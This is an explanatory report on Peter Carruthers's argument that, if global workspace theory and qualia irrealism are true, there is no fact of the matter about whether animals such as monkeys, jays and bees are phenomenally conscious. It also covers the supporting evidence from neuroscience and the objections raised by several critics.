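# Carruthers's argument that global workspace theory leaves no fact of the matter about consciousness in nonhuman minds

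## What does it mean to say there is no fact of the matter about an animal's consciousness?

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether nonhuman animals are conscious. He means that the question has no correct answer, so no discovery about animals could supply one. He is neither denying that animals are conscious nor saying that science cannot yet tell. He bases his argument on global workspace theory, one of the leading scientific theories of human consciousness, and on some claims about how people think of their own experience. He develops it in several papers from 2018 to 2020 and at length in the book *Human and Animal Minds* (2019).

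### The consciousness in dispute

The word "conscious" has several uses, and most of them are not in dispute here. A person can be conscious rather than asleep or under anaesthetic. A person or a bee can also be conscious *of* something, which means only that they perceive it. In *Consciousness Problems*, a post for the philosophy blog Brains, Carruthers (2020) grants that almost all animals are conscious in both senses, since they sleep, wake and respond to their surroundings. He also allows that many animals have what philosophers call access consciousness, which means they have mental states that are available, to a significant degree, for making decisions, simple reasoning and forming long-term memories.

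Carruthers's claim is about phenomenal consciousness, the property a mental state has when there is something it is like to be in it. Toothaches and the taste of coffee both have this property. In this report, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness unless another sense is stated. It is distinct from being awake and from perceiving. A dreamer has conscious experiences while asleep, and a sleepwalker perceives the furniture well enough to steer around it but, Carruthers thinks, has no conscious experience of it.

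Waking and perceiving come in degrees. A patient going under an anaesthetic is only partly awake, and someone walking in mist at twilight may barely make out a shape. But Carruthers writes in his 2020 post *The Negative Semantic Argument* that it is definitely like something to be half awake or to see an indistinct shape. On his view, a state is either conscious or not. Michel (2021), in a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, explains that Carruthers treats consciousness like the concept of a triangle, which a figure either is or isn't, rather than like baldness, which comes in degrees. One can be conscious of a dim light, but it is much harder to imagine being dimly conscious of a light, if that means having an experience that is only somewhat an experience.

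### The workspace

Suppose someone is talking to guests at dinner while a loaf of bread burns in the oven. For a while, the smell may reach her nose and even register in her brain without her noticing it. Once she notices it, she can say that something is burning, work out that it must be the bread, decide to leave the table, and remember the episode the next day. She can also think about the smell itself and wonder whether her guests find it as acrid as she does.

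According to global workspace theory, this change in availability is the difference between unconscious and conscious perception. On this view, a mental content is conscious when it becomes available at once to many systems in the mind, such as those for reasoning, planning, memory, speech and thought about one's own mind. These are called consumer systems, and the process that makes the content available to them is called global broadcasting. Contents compete to enter the workspace, and they need attention to get in. The psychologist Bernard Baars first proposed the theory. Its main support comes from experiments in which people sometimes see and sometimes miss the same stimulus, and widespread brain activity occurs only when they see it.

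Carruthers adds a restriction in *The Global Workspace* (2020), where he identifies consciousness with the broadcasting of nonconceptual content, meaning perceptual content that is more fine-grained than the perceiver's general concepts. The host has a concept of burnt bread, but the smell she perceives is more specific than that concept. Her recognition that it is bread may enter the workspace along with the smell, but in Carruthers's view it can only causally influence what her experience is like and is not part of the feel itself.

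He also holds that there is nothing more to the feel than this. Carruthers is a qualia irrealist, which means he denies that experiences have qualia, intrinsic and irreducibly subjective properties that no physical or functional description could capture. Many philosophers believe in qualia, and he thinks a special way of thinking tempts people to do so. It uses phenomenal concepts, which are first-person concepts that pick out an experience directly, as in "this feeling", and have no built-in connection to any concept of brains or functions. In a short piece for OUPblog, Carruthers gives the example of a person who can think of a single state either as a perception of red or as *this* feel. The two thoughts differ only in how they present the state. Philosophers call this way of explaining the puzzles of consciousness, without special properties of experience, the phenomenal concept strategy.

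Within a human brain, broadcasting seems to be as all-or-nothing as consciousness. Neural activity either stays local or reaches a threshold and spreads suddenly across the brain, an event known as ignition. Carruthers therefore rejects Daniel Dennett's comparison of consciousness to fame in the brain, since fame comes in degrees.

The human workspace feeds a particular set of consumer systems. Other animals lack some of these systems and have others in simpler or different forms. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, the slides for a talk at New York University, Carruthers (2017) lists some of what the human executive systems do: they select, rehearse and inhibit actions, direct attention, search memory, form intentions for the future and modulate emotion. One species may come close to humans in some of these abilities and another species in others. An animal's mind can therefore resemble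 a human workspace to different degrees in different respects, with no single scale for ranking the overall resemblance. Carruthers thinks, and his argument requires, that there are cases between having a global workspace of the human kind and having nothing of the sort.

### Four verdicts on a monkey

Everyone in the debate agrees that a monkey reaching for a ripe red fruit is awake and sees the red. One might then say four things about its seeing.

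One verdict is that the monkey's seeing is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like for the monkey to see that red. Black (2020) points out against Carruthers, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness*, that Baars and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the two best-known proponents of the workspace theory, both extend consciousness to other animals. Another verdict is that the seeing guides the monkey's hand but is not conscious, so there is nothing it is like for the monkey to see the red. An agnostic says that one of these two answers is right and that nobody knows which. The animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins seems close to this position; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* quotes her remark that the explanatory gap "is as wide as ever".

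The remaining verdict is Carruthers's own, that there is no fact of the matter. He means that nothing in the world or in our concepts makes either "conscious" or "not conscious" the correct answer. If scientists knew everything about the monkey's brain, including what each of its states represents and does, an agnostic would say that a fact about the monkey might still be missing, whereas Carruthers thinks that nothing would be missing and that calling the monkey conscious would only put it in a category.

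Some everyday questions also have no fact of the matter. Suppose a woman buys an old barge, moors it permanently, connects it to the mains and lives aboard. She knows the state of the hull, the terms of the mooring and how many nights a year she sleeps there, and a surveyor would find no further fact that settled whether the barge is a house. The council may have good reasons to classify it as a house for local tax, but it would be deciding how to use the word. Carruthers says much the same about animals in *The Negative Semantic Argument*. One could declare that a certain degree of resemblance to the human workspace is enough for consciousness, but that would be a stipulation rather than a discovery.

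The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, people can say that the barge is sort of a house, so they don't have to decide whether it is one. If consciousness is all-or-nothing, nobody can say that the monkey is sort of conscious. Second, nobody suspects that the barge has a hidden essence that makes it a house, whereas many people feel that something either "lights up" inside the monkey or does not. That feeling would be right if there were qualia, and Carruthers accepts in his slides that for a believer in qualia, which animal states have them is a substantive question. Only someone who has already given up belief in qualia can therefore conclude that there is no fact of the matter.

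The claim is also limited to consciousness. There are still many facts about what a monkey perceives, wants, remembers and can work out, and Carruthers would like scientists to spend their time on those. He does not attribute the lack of an answer about consciousness to an ambiguous or vague word. In the discussion of *The Positive Semantic Argument* (2020), a reader suggested ambiguity. Carruthers replied that phenomenal concepts carry no commitment about underlying structures or functional roles, and suggested "a sort of indeterminacy, perhaps" instead.

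### The argument in outline

The whole argument runs as follows.

1. A conscious experience in a human being is globally broadcast nonconceptual content and nothing more. There are no qualia.
2. Consciousness is all-or-nothing. It makes no sense to say that a mental state is partly conscious.
3. Within a human brain, global broadcasting is all-or-nothing too, so the theory fits the human case.
4. Across species, minds resemble the human workspace in varying degrees and in different respects.
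5. Nothing in the world or in our concepts fixes how much resemblance, or resemblance in which respects, is enough for consciousness.
6. So where a creature's mind resembles the human workspace only in part, there is no fact of the matter about whether its states are conscious.

The argument depends mainly on step 5. Steps 2 to 4 show only that a yes-or-no concept is being applied to cases that vary by degree in several respects. The concept could still have a boundary among those cases, in a place nobody has thought to look. Carruthers offers two arguments to exclude this possibility. The negative semantic argument is that nothing in our use of phenomenal concepts fixes which nonhuman states they apply to. The positive semantic argument is that nobody can evaluate the condition under which a nonhuman state would be "like this", because it requires imagining the animal with a mind quite unlike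 the one it has.

Step 6 allows exceptions. Black reports that Carruthers would accept an animal as conscious if its mind were similar enough to a human mind to qualify under any reasonable way of weighing the similarities. He expects very few such animals, perhaps none.

The conclusion is also conditional. Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, describes the thesis as the claim that if a global workspace theory is correct and fully reductive, there are no substantive facts to discover about consciousness in other animals. A reader who is sure that there is a fact about whether dogs are conscious can therefore reject step 1 instead of accepting the conclusion. Michel leans this way. He does not think the evidence for the workspace theory is strong enough to make anyone give up the intuition that the question has an answer.

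### How Carruthers came to this view

Carruthers has published on animal experience since 1989, and for much of that time he held a different view. In *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000) he defended a higher-order theory, on which a perceptual state is conscious when it is available to a faculty for thinking about one's own mental states. This availability gives the state a second content. A perception of a green leaf represents green, and it also represents *seeming green*, which supplies the subjective side of the experience. In a creature that cannot think about its own mental states, the perception would have only the first content. It was (and is) controversial whether chimpanzees can think about their own mental states, and Carruthers reasoned that if they cannot, probably no nonhuman animal is conscious. He meant this as a factual claim and was ready to withdraw it if chimpanzees or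 dolphins turned out to have the ability.

He then argued, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, that the result was less dramatic than it sounds. (The paper is usually dated 2005, but Carruthers's own list, the University of Maryland's *Articles on animals*, has it under 2004.) For example, a shopper and a monkey might each pick a fruit for its luscious red colour. The shopper's perception is conscious and the monkey's, on the higher-order theory, probably is not. Yet both choices have the same explanation, which is that each sees red, takes it as a sign of ripeness and wants ripe fruit. He thinks the shopper would choose the same fruit even without her representation of *seeming red*. Comparative psychologists could therefore go on explaining human and animal behaviour in the same terms, whichever theory of consciousness was true.

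Carruthers treated experimental evidence the same way. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig had studied monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side, training them to press a button when no light appeared. When a light came on in the blind half of the visual field, the monkeys pressed that button, although other tests showed that they could detect such lights. Many people inferred that the monkeys had lost conscious vision there, and so must have had it before. Carruthers replied that pressing the button expresses only the judgement that no light is present. The monkey need not be commenting on its own experience, and only that would require higher-order thought.

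In the same paper he argued that broadcasting alone does not make a state conscious. He wrote that animals may well have globally broadcast states, but that these would not be conscious without a faculty of higher-order thought to receive them. According to Simon's review of *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers later accepted the workspace theory because he came to think that it was simpler than his own and could meet every condition that had favoured his own, including one he had earlier thought it failed. In his new view, thought about one's own mind is still one of the consumer systems that receive the broadcast.

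Carruthers concluded that the change left the question of whether animals are conscious without an answer. In the discussion of *Consciousness Problems* he says that he used to assume a theory of this type would make consciousness widespread among animals, many of which have broadcasting of some sort. He presented the argument in the New York talk of November 2017, where his last slide tells the audience to "stop asking whether animals are conscious", and published it in 2018 in "The problem of animal consciousness" and "Comparative psychology without consciousness". The book followed in 2019. By then he had given up the theory that first led him to think that little depends on the question, for science or for the treatment of animals, but he still held that view, and in 2020 he devoted a paper to it, "Stop caring about consciousness".

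## Why does Carruthers equate human consciousness with global broadcasting?

Step 1 of the argument is that a conscious experience in a human being is identical to globally broadcast nonconceptual content, rather than something that such content causes or accompanies. Carruthers grants in *The Global Workspace* that experiments cannot establish this by themselves. Experiments show which processes go with conscious experience, and their results would be the same if broadcasting produced something further. He therefore needs two arguments, one that the workspace theory fits human consciousness better than its rivals do, and another that broadcasting produces nothing further.

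### Four conditions on a theory

In *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers sets four conditions that a theory of consciousness has to meet, which Simon lays out in his review of the book. One is that the theory must allow for experience to be fine-grained, because people can consciously tell apart more than they have concepts for. For example, someone choosing paint may see that two off-whites differ, although she has no concept of either shade beyond "this one" and "that one".

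A theory also has to allow for much unconscious perception. The brain processes vision in two main streams, a dorsal stream that guides movement and a ventral stream that identifies objects. Carruthers holds that unconscious perception is widespread in the ventral stream too, so a theory can't equate conscious seeing with ventral processing and needs another way to distinguish it from unconscious seeing.

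The next condition concerns the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why brain processes should come with any experience at all. Carruthers thinks one can identify consciousness by the thoughts it gives rise to. A person attending to a pain can think that her brain might have been just as it is while *this* was different or missing. Consciousness must therefore be something people can think about in that way. The remaining condition is that consciousness is all-or-nothing. As Simon explains, this means that a person either is or is not having an experience, however intense it is.

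The conditions about fineness of grain and unconscious perception rest on observations about how people perceive. The other two come from how adults think about their own experience and are easier to dispute. Simon accepts the hard-problem condition as a way of specifying what is being discussed, but thinks Carruthers relies on it too heavily.

### How the rivals fail

Carruthers argues that three well-known theories fail the all-or-nothing condition as well as the conditions about unconscious perception and the hard problem. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, equates consciousness with information that a system integrates as a whole. Bjorn Merker's theory places consciousness in integrative processes in the brainstem, so a creature could be conscious without a cerebral cortex. Ned Block's theory allows conscious contents in a fragile short-term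 memory that holds more than a person can report.

All three theories allow consciousness to occur in processing that never reaches the systems people use to reflect and report, which seems to be why Carruthers objects to them. Much of what he counts as unconscious perception involves such processing, and people can't puzzle over a state that never becomes available for reflection. He also sees no sharp threshold in this processing that would match the all-or-nothing character of experience.

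Carruthers considers Block's theory the most plausible competitor. People who glimpse a crowded display often feel that they saw all of it, yet they can hold only a few items in mind long enough to report them. If a cue points to one place after the display vanishes, they can often report the item that was there, whichever place is cued. Block infers that they were conscious of all the items. Carruthers replies that they were conscious of only a few items and the gist of the scene, which the brain extracts quickly and without focused attention. He holds that the other details stayed in an unconscious memory, and that an item became conscious only when the cue drew attention to it.

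Both accounts predict the same reports, so reports cannot decide between them. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues note in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that several critics have found it hard to distinguish supposed experience without access from ordinary unconscious processing. Carruthers can appeal to the hard-problem condition, since people cannot puzzle over details they cannot access. Simon is not persuaded, and argues that phenomenal concepts might pick out the sort of memory structure Block describes, depending on how those concepts get their reference.

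David Rosenthal's higher-order theory fails for a different reason. On that theory, a state is conscious when the person actually has a thought about being in it. This explains unconscious perception and how people can puzzle over their experience. But thoughts consist of concepts, and if the thought determines what the experience is like, the experience can be no more detailed than the thinker's concepts. The theory therefore cannot explain the two off-whites well.

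The remaining theory is the one Carruthers used to hold, on which a perception of green also represents *seeming green*. In *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*, he bases this second content on consumer semantics, the view that a state's content depends partly on what the systems that receive it can do with it.

Carruthers believes that this dual-content theory and the workspace theory both meet all four conditions, and he prefers the workspace theory because it needs only the first content. He once used the second content to explain the subjective side of experience, but he now uses phenomenal concepts instead, so his appeal to simplicity depends on his account of what those concepts can do.

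### Ignition and the evidence for it

The experiments that impress Carruthers most keep the stimulus the same while the experience varies. In backward masking, a researcher briefly flashes a faint image, then shows another that can prevent the person from seeing the first. In the attentional blink, a stimulus competes for attention with a later one. People notice the stimulus on only about 50% of trials, even though its strength and duration stay fixed. The researcher can then compare brain activity between trials where people saw the stimulus and trials where they missed it. According to Carruthers, activity stays local when people miss the stimulus and becomes global when they see it.

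Workspace theorists attribute the difference to ignition. A sensory signal grows or fades in the areas that first process it. If it passes a threshold, neurons with long-range connections take it up, and activity reverberates through a network joining the frontal and parietal regions. Attention helps a signal reach the threshold but does not guarantee it, because, as Carruthers points out, the signal may be too weak. He uses the suddenness of ignition to explain why humans have no half-conscious states.

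Other experiments use stimuli that are easy to see. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and the person sees the two alternately even though the pictures stay the same. Carruthers cites a study by Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012), who recorded from neurons in monkeys using a variant of this method. They showed a picture to one eye and then flashed a different picture to the other, which normally makes the first disappear from view. The monkeys did not have to report anything. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired when the picture they responded to most strongly was visible, and their firing dropped when the other picture suppressed it.

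This evidence is slightly awkward for Carruthers, who denies that there is any fact about whether the monkeys' seeing was conscious. He can still use the recordings to suggest that a visible content reaches the prefrontal cortex even when the animal has no response to prepare, and people's reports of what they see can link such activity to consciousness. Black takes the difficulty further, arguing that if only capacities unique to humans can define the workspace, much of the standard evidence for the theory becomes weaker.

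In most experiments people have to report what they see, so frontal activity might reflect deciding and answering rather than consciousness. Carruthers replies that the activity persists when people have to give the same kind of response whether or not they see the stimulus, as when they must guess the orientation of a line. He says it also persists when people watch without responding.

Mudrik and colleagues give a less favourable picture. When participants don't have to report what they see, prefrontal activity is usually much less extensive, while activity in sensory areas changes little. Yet most of these studies still find that some part of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, remains linked with conscious seeing. Mudrik and colleagues conclude that workspace theorists should revise their prediction of "global" or "widespread" activity, but can still claim that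 the prefrontal cortex is necessary. Carruthers can reply that his theory requires contents to be available to many systems, not that all those systems be using them. But then the spread of activity is less direct evidence of broadcasting than he takes it to be.

Michel thinks Carruthers has answered the worry about reports but overlooked a more serious one. Experimenters usually make a stimulus invisible by weakening the signal it produces until people can barely discriminate it. When people do see the stimulus, the signal is stronger and they also perform better in other ways. The extra brain activity may therefore reflect how well they perceived the stimulus rather than whether they were conscious of it. Michel calls this confound "performance capacity" and finds it in nearly all the experiments cited in support of the workspace theory.

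Holding the physical stimulus constant does not remove the problem. Suppose that someone sees a masked digit on half of the trials. Random variation in her brain may have made the signal stronger on those trials, and she may also be much better at naming the digit on them. A better experiment would compare trials on which she performs equally well but reports different experiences. One of two attempts at this that Michel mentions, by Persaud and colleagues (2011), concerned blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they deny seeing. The study found activity related to awareness in prefrontal and parietal areas that better performance could not fully explain. This gives Carruthers some support, but several higher-order theories also predict prefrontal activity in conscious perception, so the finding does not support broadcasting in particular.

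In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large adversarial test of the workspace theory and integrated information theory, in which supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what each predicted. They disagreed about what happens in the brain while an experience lasts. If a face stays on a screen for a second or so, integrated information theorists expect activity in sensory areas at the back of the brain to continue as long as the face is there. Workspace theorists expect a brief ignition when the face appears and another when it vanishes, since each event changes what is in the workspace.

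The results went partly against both theories. The consortium did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex that integrated information theorists had predicted, and it found little sign of ignition when images disappeared. Mudrik and colleagues survey several recent experiments in which participants did not report what they saw, and likewise find some support for both sides. In those experiments, ignition appeared mostly at the onset of a stimulus. This helps Carruthers somewhat, because onset is where he needs a sharp step between unconscious and conscious seeing. But people are also conscious of a face's disappearance, and global workspace theory offers no obvious reason to treat that change differently.

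The workspace theory is therefore still a leading theory, but it is not established. Mudrik and colleagues count at least two dozen theories of consciousness and suggest combining parts of the main ones. In their view, a content becomes conscious only if it has the right sensory structure and the rest of the system can access it. Carruthers also sets two conditions, requiring a content to be nonconceptual and to be broadcast. Unlike them, he holds that this is a full account of what consciousness is, a claim that no brain recording could establish.

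### From correlation to identity

Even if experiments showed that broadcasting accompanies every experience people report, Chalmers would still ask why it should give rise to experience. A reader quoted him to this effect in the discussion of *Reducing the Phenomenal*, another of Carruthers's 2020 posts for the Brains blog. Carruthers answered that the question presupposes that experience is something over and above accessible, fine-grained content. If it is not, there is nothing for broadcasting to give rise to.

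He must then explain why the presumption comes so naturally, and he does so with the phenomenal concept strategy. According to Papineau's *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, most contemporary materialists, who think the mind is physical, use some form of this strategy. They accept that people can have all the puzzling thoughts about consciousness that their opponents describe, but they attribute those thoughts to a peculiarity of our concepts rather than of experience.

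In Frank Jackson's story, Mary has grown up in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If this is a new fact, it must be nonphysical, since she already knew all the physical ones. Carruthers and Veillet (2007), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, reply that she has instead acquired a new concept. She can now think "so *this* is what it is like to see red", a true thought that she could not have had in her room. But the thought may be about the same physical state that her textbooks described.

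Mary's textbooks could not have given her the phenomenal concept because it is conceptually isolated, which means that no description in physical, functional or representational terms entails that it applies to anything. Carruthers once took phenomenal concepts to be recognitional, like the concept a person uses to recognise a familiar face. He changed his mind because Mary has her thought when she first sees colour, and nobody can recognise something they have never encountered. Following Jesse Prinz, he now takes phenomenal concepts to be indexicals based on acquaintance. They work like "this", and a person can use one when the experience itself is available to her.

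Carruthers thinks there is nothing mysterious about acquaintance of this kind. When a shade of red enters the workspace, it reaches the systems that judge and report. A person may then think "this is the colour we should paint the living room", where "this" refers to the colour. Or she may think "this is what it is like to see red", where she tacitly uses the concept of experience as well, and "this" refers to her perceptual state. Simon adds that the concept of experience comes from the system for thinking about minds, which also receives the broadcast.

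Other defenders of the strategy describe phenomenal concepts differently. Papineau raises a problem for any account on which a person must be having or imagining an experience to think about it. After seeing a rose, Mary can truly think that she is now neither having *that* experience nor imagining it. Papineau now likens phenomenal concepts to stored templates, which refer to the same thing each time they are used. The disagreement does not affect the strategy as a whole, because the strategy requires only that the concepts be conceptually isolated.

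The isolation of phenomenal concepts also explains why people can conceive of zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that is physically and functionally identical to a human being but has no conscious experience. Many people can conceive of one, and some philosophers conclude from this that consciousness must be something more than the physical facts. Carruthers and Veillet agree that zombies are conceivable. A description of the zombie's body and brain uses only physical and functional concepts, while the thought that *this* is present uses a phenomenal concept. The description doesn't entail anything about whether *this* is present, so one can always add "but it lacks this" without contradiction. The same isolation explains why a scientific explanation of experience never feels complete.

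Chalmers, the strategy's best-known critic, describes it in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* as placing the gap between two sets of concepts and not between physical processes and consciousness. Carruthers and Veillet set out his objection as a dilemma. If we characterise phenomenal concepts in the first person, as concepts like the one I am now using for this feeling, then it is conceivable that a zombie lacks them, and they are as hard to explain physically as consciousness was. If we characterise them by their functional role, a zombie must have them too. Chalmers argues that a zombie is still not in our position regarding consciousness, so the concepts cannot explain our position.

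Carruthers and Veillet reject the last step. They think that concepts with the right functional role are enough to explain why people find zombies conceivable and explanations of consciousness unsatisfying. In the discussion of *The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers defends this view by imagining a zombie who conceives of a zombie. By definition, this zombie has the same broadcast states as a human being, and he can form the same isolated concepts of them. An observer who knew only these facts could predict that he will one day look at something red and think that there could be a creature just like him that lacked *this*. The facts explain his puzzlement about consciousness without mentioning any special properties of experience. Since they are also true of human beings, they explain our puzzlement too, and Carruthers concludes that the zombie has whatever we have.

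Carruthers expects that people may still feel that the zombie only acts as if he were conscious, and that when he thinks "this" there is nothing there for him to think about. Their concept of their own experience is isolated from every description of the zombie, so they can always think that he lacks what they have. This reply is consistent, but it implies that no conviction about one's own experience, however strong, could count as evidence for qualia, because the strategy predicts that people would have that conviction whether or not qualia exist.

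### Does the strategy prove the identity?

Carruthers's main reason for saying that consciousness is broadcasting, rather than something that merely occurs with it, is that the theory can go on to explain "why people find phenomenal consciousness so puzzling" (quoted in Black). Broadcast states reach the systems for reflection and higher-order thought, which a person uses when she forms the concept "this feeling" and starts to wonder about it. The workspace theory thus explains both the experience and the puzzlement. Carruthers adds in *The Global Workspace* that anyone who already has principled reasons to reject nonphysical qualia may infer by default that consciousness is broadcasting.

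This argument appeals to economy and doesn't prove that there are no qualia. If people would believe in qualia whether or not there were any, their belief is no reason to posit them. Most physicalists will be content with that. It is harder to say whether the strategy favours the workspace theory in particular. It explains why the states people puzzle over are ones that reach reflection, but Block could accept this and maintain that there are other conscious states that people never get to puzzle over. To exclude those, Carruthers has to rely on the hard-problem condition. Black would reject the reasoning earlier, since he denies that a scientific theory of consciousness has to explain the isolation of phenomenal concepts at all.

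Carruthers and Veillet also acknowledge that the strategy works only if one can understand what a mental state represents without appealing to consciousness. Otherwise the puzzles would return in the account of concepts. They defend this assumption by pointing out that cognitive science constantly uses representations without mentioning how anything feels. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, explains that Carruthers therefore treats representation as a legitimate psychological property in its own right. He reduces consciousness to mental contents and what they do, but does not try to reduce those contents to patterns of firing neurons.

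### What qualia irrealism denies

Carruthers denies that there are qualia, but he does not deny that people feel things. In the discussion of *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he separates two uses of the word. "Qualia" may mean whatever property gives rise to the thought experiments about zombies and Mary. He accepts qualia in this sense, since he thinks the property is globally broadcast nonconceptual content. More often, philosophers use the word for intrinsically subjective properties, which he rejects. On his view, a toothache is real and it hurts, but its hurting is nothing over and above its being a perceptual state with a certain content and a certain place in the mind.

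This puts Carruthers near illusionism, the view that phenomenal properties do not exist but that introspection, or some other brain mechanism, makes it seem that they do. The philosopher Keith Frankish is its leading defender. Carruthers acknowledges the resemblance but declines the label. He holds that people do have phenomenal consciousness and that it is broadcast content, so they are mistaken only if they theorize that it must be something else.

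Barcellos reports another reason. Carruthers thinks that illusions arise spontaneously, as when two equal lines look unequal, whereas people come to believe in qualia by spelling out certain thoughts and constructing philosophical arguments. The contrast is probably not so sharp. Carruthers writes in his OUPblog piece that people are tacit dualists from birth, and that this is partly why they take the thought experiments seriously. Papineau thinks that everyone has a basic intuition, before doing any philosophy, that mind and brain are distinct. Carruthers could answer that a vague sense of the mind's separateness is not yet a belief in qualia. If he is right, people still need a little philosophy to acquire that belief.

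### What would be left to discover

Carruthers's conclusion about animals depends on this denial. If broadcasting merely accompanied consciousness, and a law of nature joined the two, that law would either cover the kind of broadcasting found in monkeys or not. There would then be a fact about whether monkeys are conscious, even if nobody could find it out. But if human consciousness is identical to global broadcasting, there can be no such law, which is why Carruthers can say that calling a fully understood animal conscious would only put it in a category.

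Eric Thomson, a reader who took part in the discussion of *The Negative Semantic Argument*, objected that such a theory leaves experience out. He imagined alien scientists with no concept of subjective experience who study an animal until they know everything about its brain and the information it processes. He thought they would still miss the important fact that the animal has experiences. He did not require them to learn what those experiences are like. But even Mary in her room knows that other people experience colour, and he thought a good theory should bring the aliens at least that far. He concluded that science, as the aliens practise it, would leave out some truths about experience, though he did not think this refuted physicalism.

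Carruthers replied that the complaint could mean two things. The first is that knowing the theory does not give a person the experience. This is true but no objection to the theory, since theories are not supposed to cause what they describe. The second is that the theory does not explain why she should undergo *this*. The phenomenal concept strategy explains why she can still think that, however good the theory is, and Carruthers holds that a rational person should then be satisfied.

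Thomson answered that he wanted only to know whether experience is present. Carruthers replied with the example of a zombie who conceives of a zombie. The aliens could work out that a creature with human functions will form isolated concepts of its own states and be puzzled by them, and he thought this was reason enough to believe that it has whatever we have. This is a good answer for humans, but it doesn't help with a cat, which so far as anyone knows never wonders whether a creature just like it could lack *this*. Carruthers agreed that his theory does not establish whether a cat has states like his own, but he considered this a fault only if experience is an extra, intrinsically subjective property. Thomson replied that it is a fault if experiences are real, wherever they occur.

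Thomson also objected more directly to the conclusion about animals. Suppose that cats are conscious, and that the isolation of our concepts prevents us from knowing what their experiences are like. Then our account of what people can know should allow for both facts. He said that to infer that there is no fact of the matter, Carruthers would have to assume verificationism, the doctrine that a claim nobody could check has no truth value.

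Qualia irrealism gives Carruthers a partial answer. He says there is no fact about whether the cat is conscious because, once one has listed everything the cat's mind contains and does, no property remains for the fact to be about. His reason is not that nobody could check. But the cat could be conscious without any further property. If the concept "experience like this" already applied to states such as the cat's, the cat would be conscious, and its consciousness would consist entirely in functional facts that the aliens know. Carruthers therefore needs an argument about the concept as well, because denying qualia leaves open that the concept has a definite boundary with the cat on one side of it.

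## Why does the theory stop giving answers outside the human case?

If the concept of experience either definitely applied to cats or definitely didn't, something would have to determine which, and global workspace theory is a natural place to look. One might hope to settle whether an animal is conscious by checking which of the human consumer systems it has, meaning the systems that use globally broadcast information.

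### The systems that receive the broadcast

In his 2017 slides, Carruthers groups the human consumer systems under verbal report, awareness of one's own mental states, executive function, long-term memory and sustained emotional reactions. Much of executive function draws on working memory, the capacity to keep something in mind and do something with it. Carruthers (2014), in *Evolution of Working Memory*, describes this capacity as fundamental to learning, following speech and text, planning and deliberate reasoning. A rhesus monkey, a crow or jay, and a honeybee compare with an adult human roughly as follows:

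| System | Rhesus monkey | Crow or jay | Honeybee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | absent | absent | absent |
| Awareness of own mental states | disputed | little evidence | little evidence |
| Working memory | present | present | partial, lasting seconds |
| Planning and control of action | partial | partial | limited |
| Long-term memory | present | present | present for places, colours and scents |
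| Sustained emotional reactions | present | probably present | disputed |

Only verbal report is easy to assess. As Barcellos notes, no known animal is capable of it. Awareness of one's own mind is much harder to test for. Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, sometimes let them choose between taking a memory test for a good reward and skipping it for a poorer one. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests he imposed, which suggests that they could tell whether they remembered. Carruthers is sceptical about such results. According to Simon, Carruthers argues that awareness of one's own mind depends on the ability to understand other minds, and that there is little evidence of that ability outside the primates.

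Some birds do well at planning. Nicola Clayton and her colleagues let western scrub jays learn that one compartment of their cage never had food in the morning. When the jays unexpectedly got a chance to store food in the evening, they put more of it there than in a compartment where breakfast always came. New Caledonian crows make tools, and some have used one tool to get another, which rhesus monkeys seldom if ever do in the wild. So crows may come closer than monkeys to human planning, even though monkeys are more like humans in being aware of their own minds.

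Birch (2020) says in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that a bee has about a million neurons, compared with roughly 100 billion in a human. Yet Martin Giurfa and his colleagues taught honeybees to look at a colour at the entrance to a maze, fly on, and choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then did the same with patterns they had never had to match before, which means they could keep a sample in mind for a moment and apply a general rule to it. Michel remarks that a brain the size of a sesame seed leaves little room for human-style broadcasting, but he allows that a bee may sometimes broadcast a content on a small scale.

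Simon reports that Carruthers, in his book, finds similarities to humans in a wide range of species, including a central workspace, reasoning and the inhibition of impulses. But Carruthers does not think that these species fall on a single scale. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, distinguish five ways in which animals may differ: how rich their perception is, how rich their evaluations are, how unified their experience is at one time, how continuous it is over time, and how self-conscious they are. They present these as ways in which consciousness itself varies, which Carruthers would not accept, but their framework gives a similar reason to doubt that anyone could rank animals in a single order.

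### Where the mismatch comes from

In an adult human, the consumer systems are much the same from one occasion to the next, so ignition gives a definite answer each time. In a monkey, the answer also depends on whether the systems that receive the workspace's contents are enough like the human ones. That similarity is a matter of degree, and ignition cannot settle how much is enough, because it concerns only whether a signal spreads, not which systems it reaches.

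A reader of *The Negative Semantic Argument* suggested that if broadcasting in another species is all-or-nothing, one could argue that its contents are conscious too. Carruthers told a different reader that he was making no claim about how the timing of broadcasting differs between species. He can therefore accept that broadcasting starts as suddenly in monkeys as in humans, and still deny that this settles whether its contents are conscious in monkeys.

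We could use the theory to tell whether the monkey is conscious if it specified how many consumer systems a workspace needs, and which ones. In the discussion of *The Positive Semantic Argument*, someone asked whether a single consumer system would be enough. Carruthers answered that there is no fact of the matter beyond the systems found in mature humans.

Birch imagines a mind losing systems one at a time, perhaps verbal report and then thought about other minds. It seems arbitrary to require the full human set, with its capacities for language, norms and social life. But if any set were enough, very simple robots would be conscious. To find out which systems a mind can lose and still be conscious, researchers would already need to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, which is what they wanted to learn from the theory.

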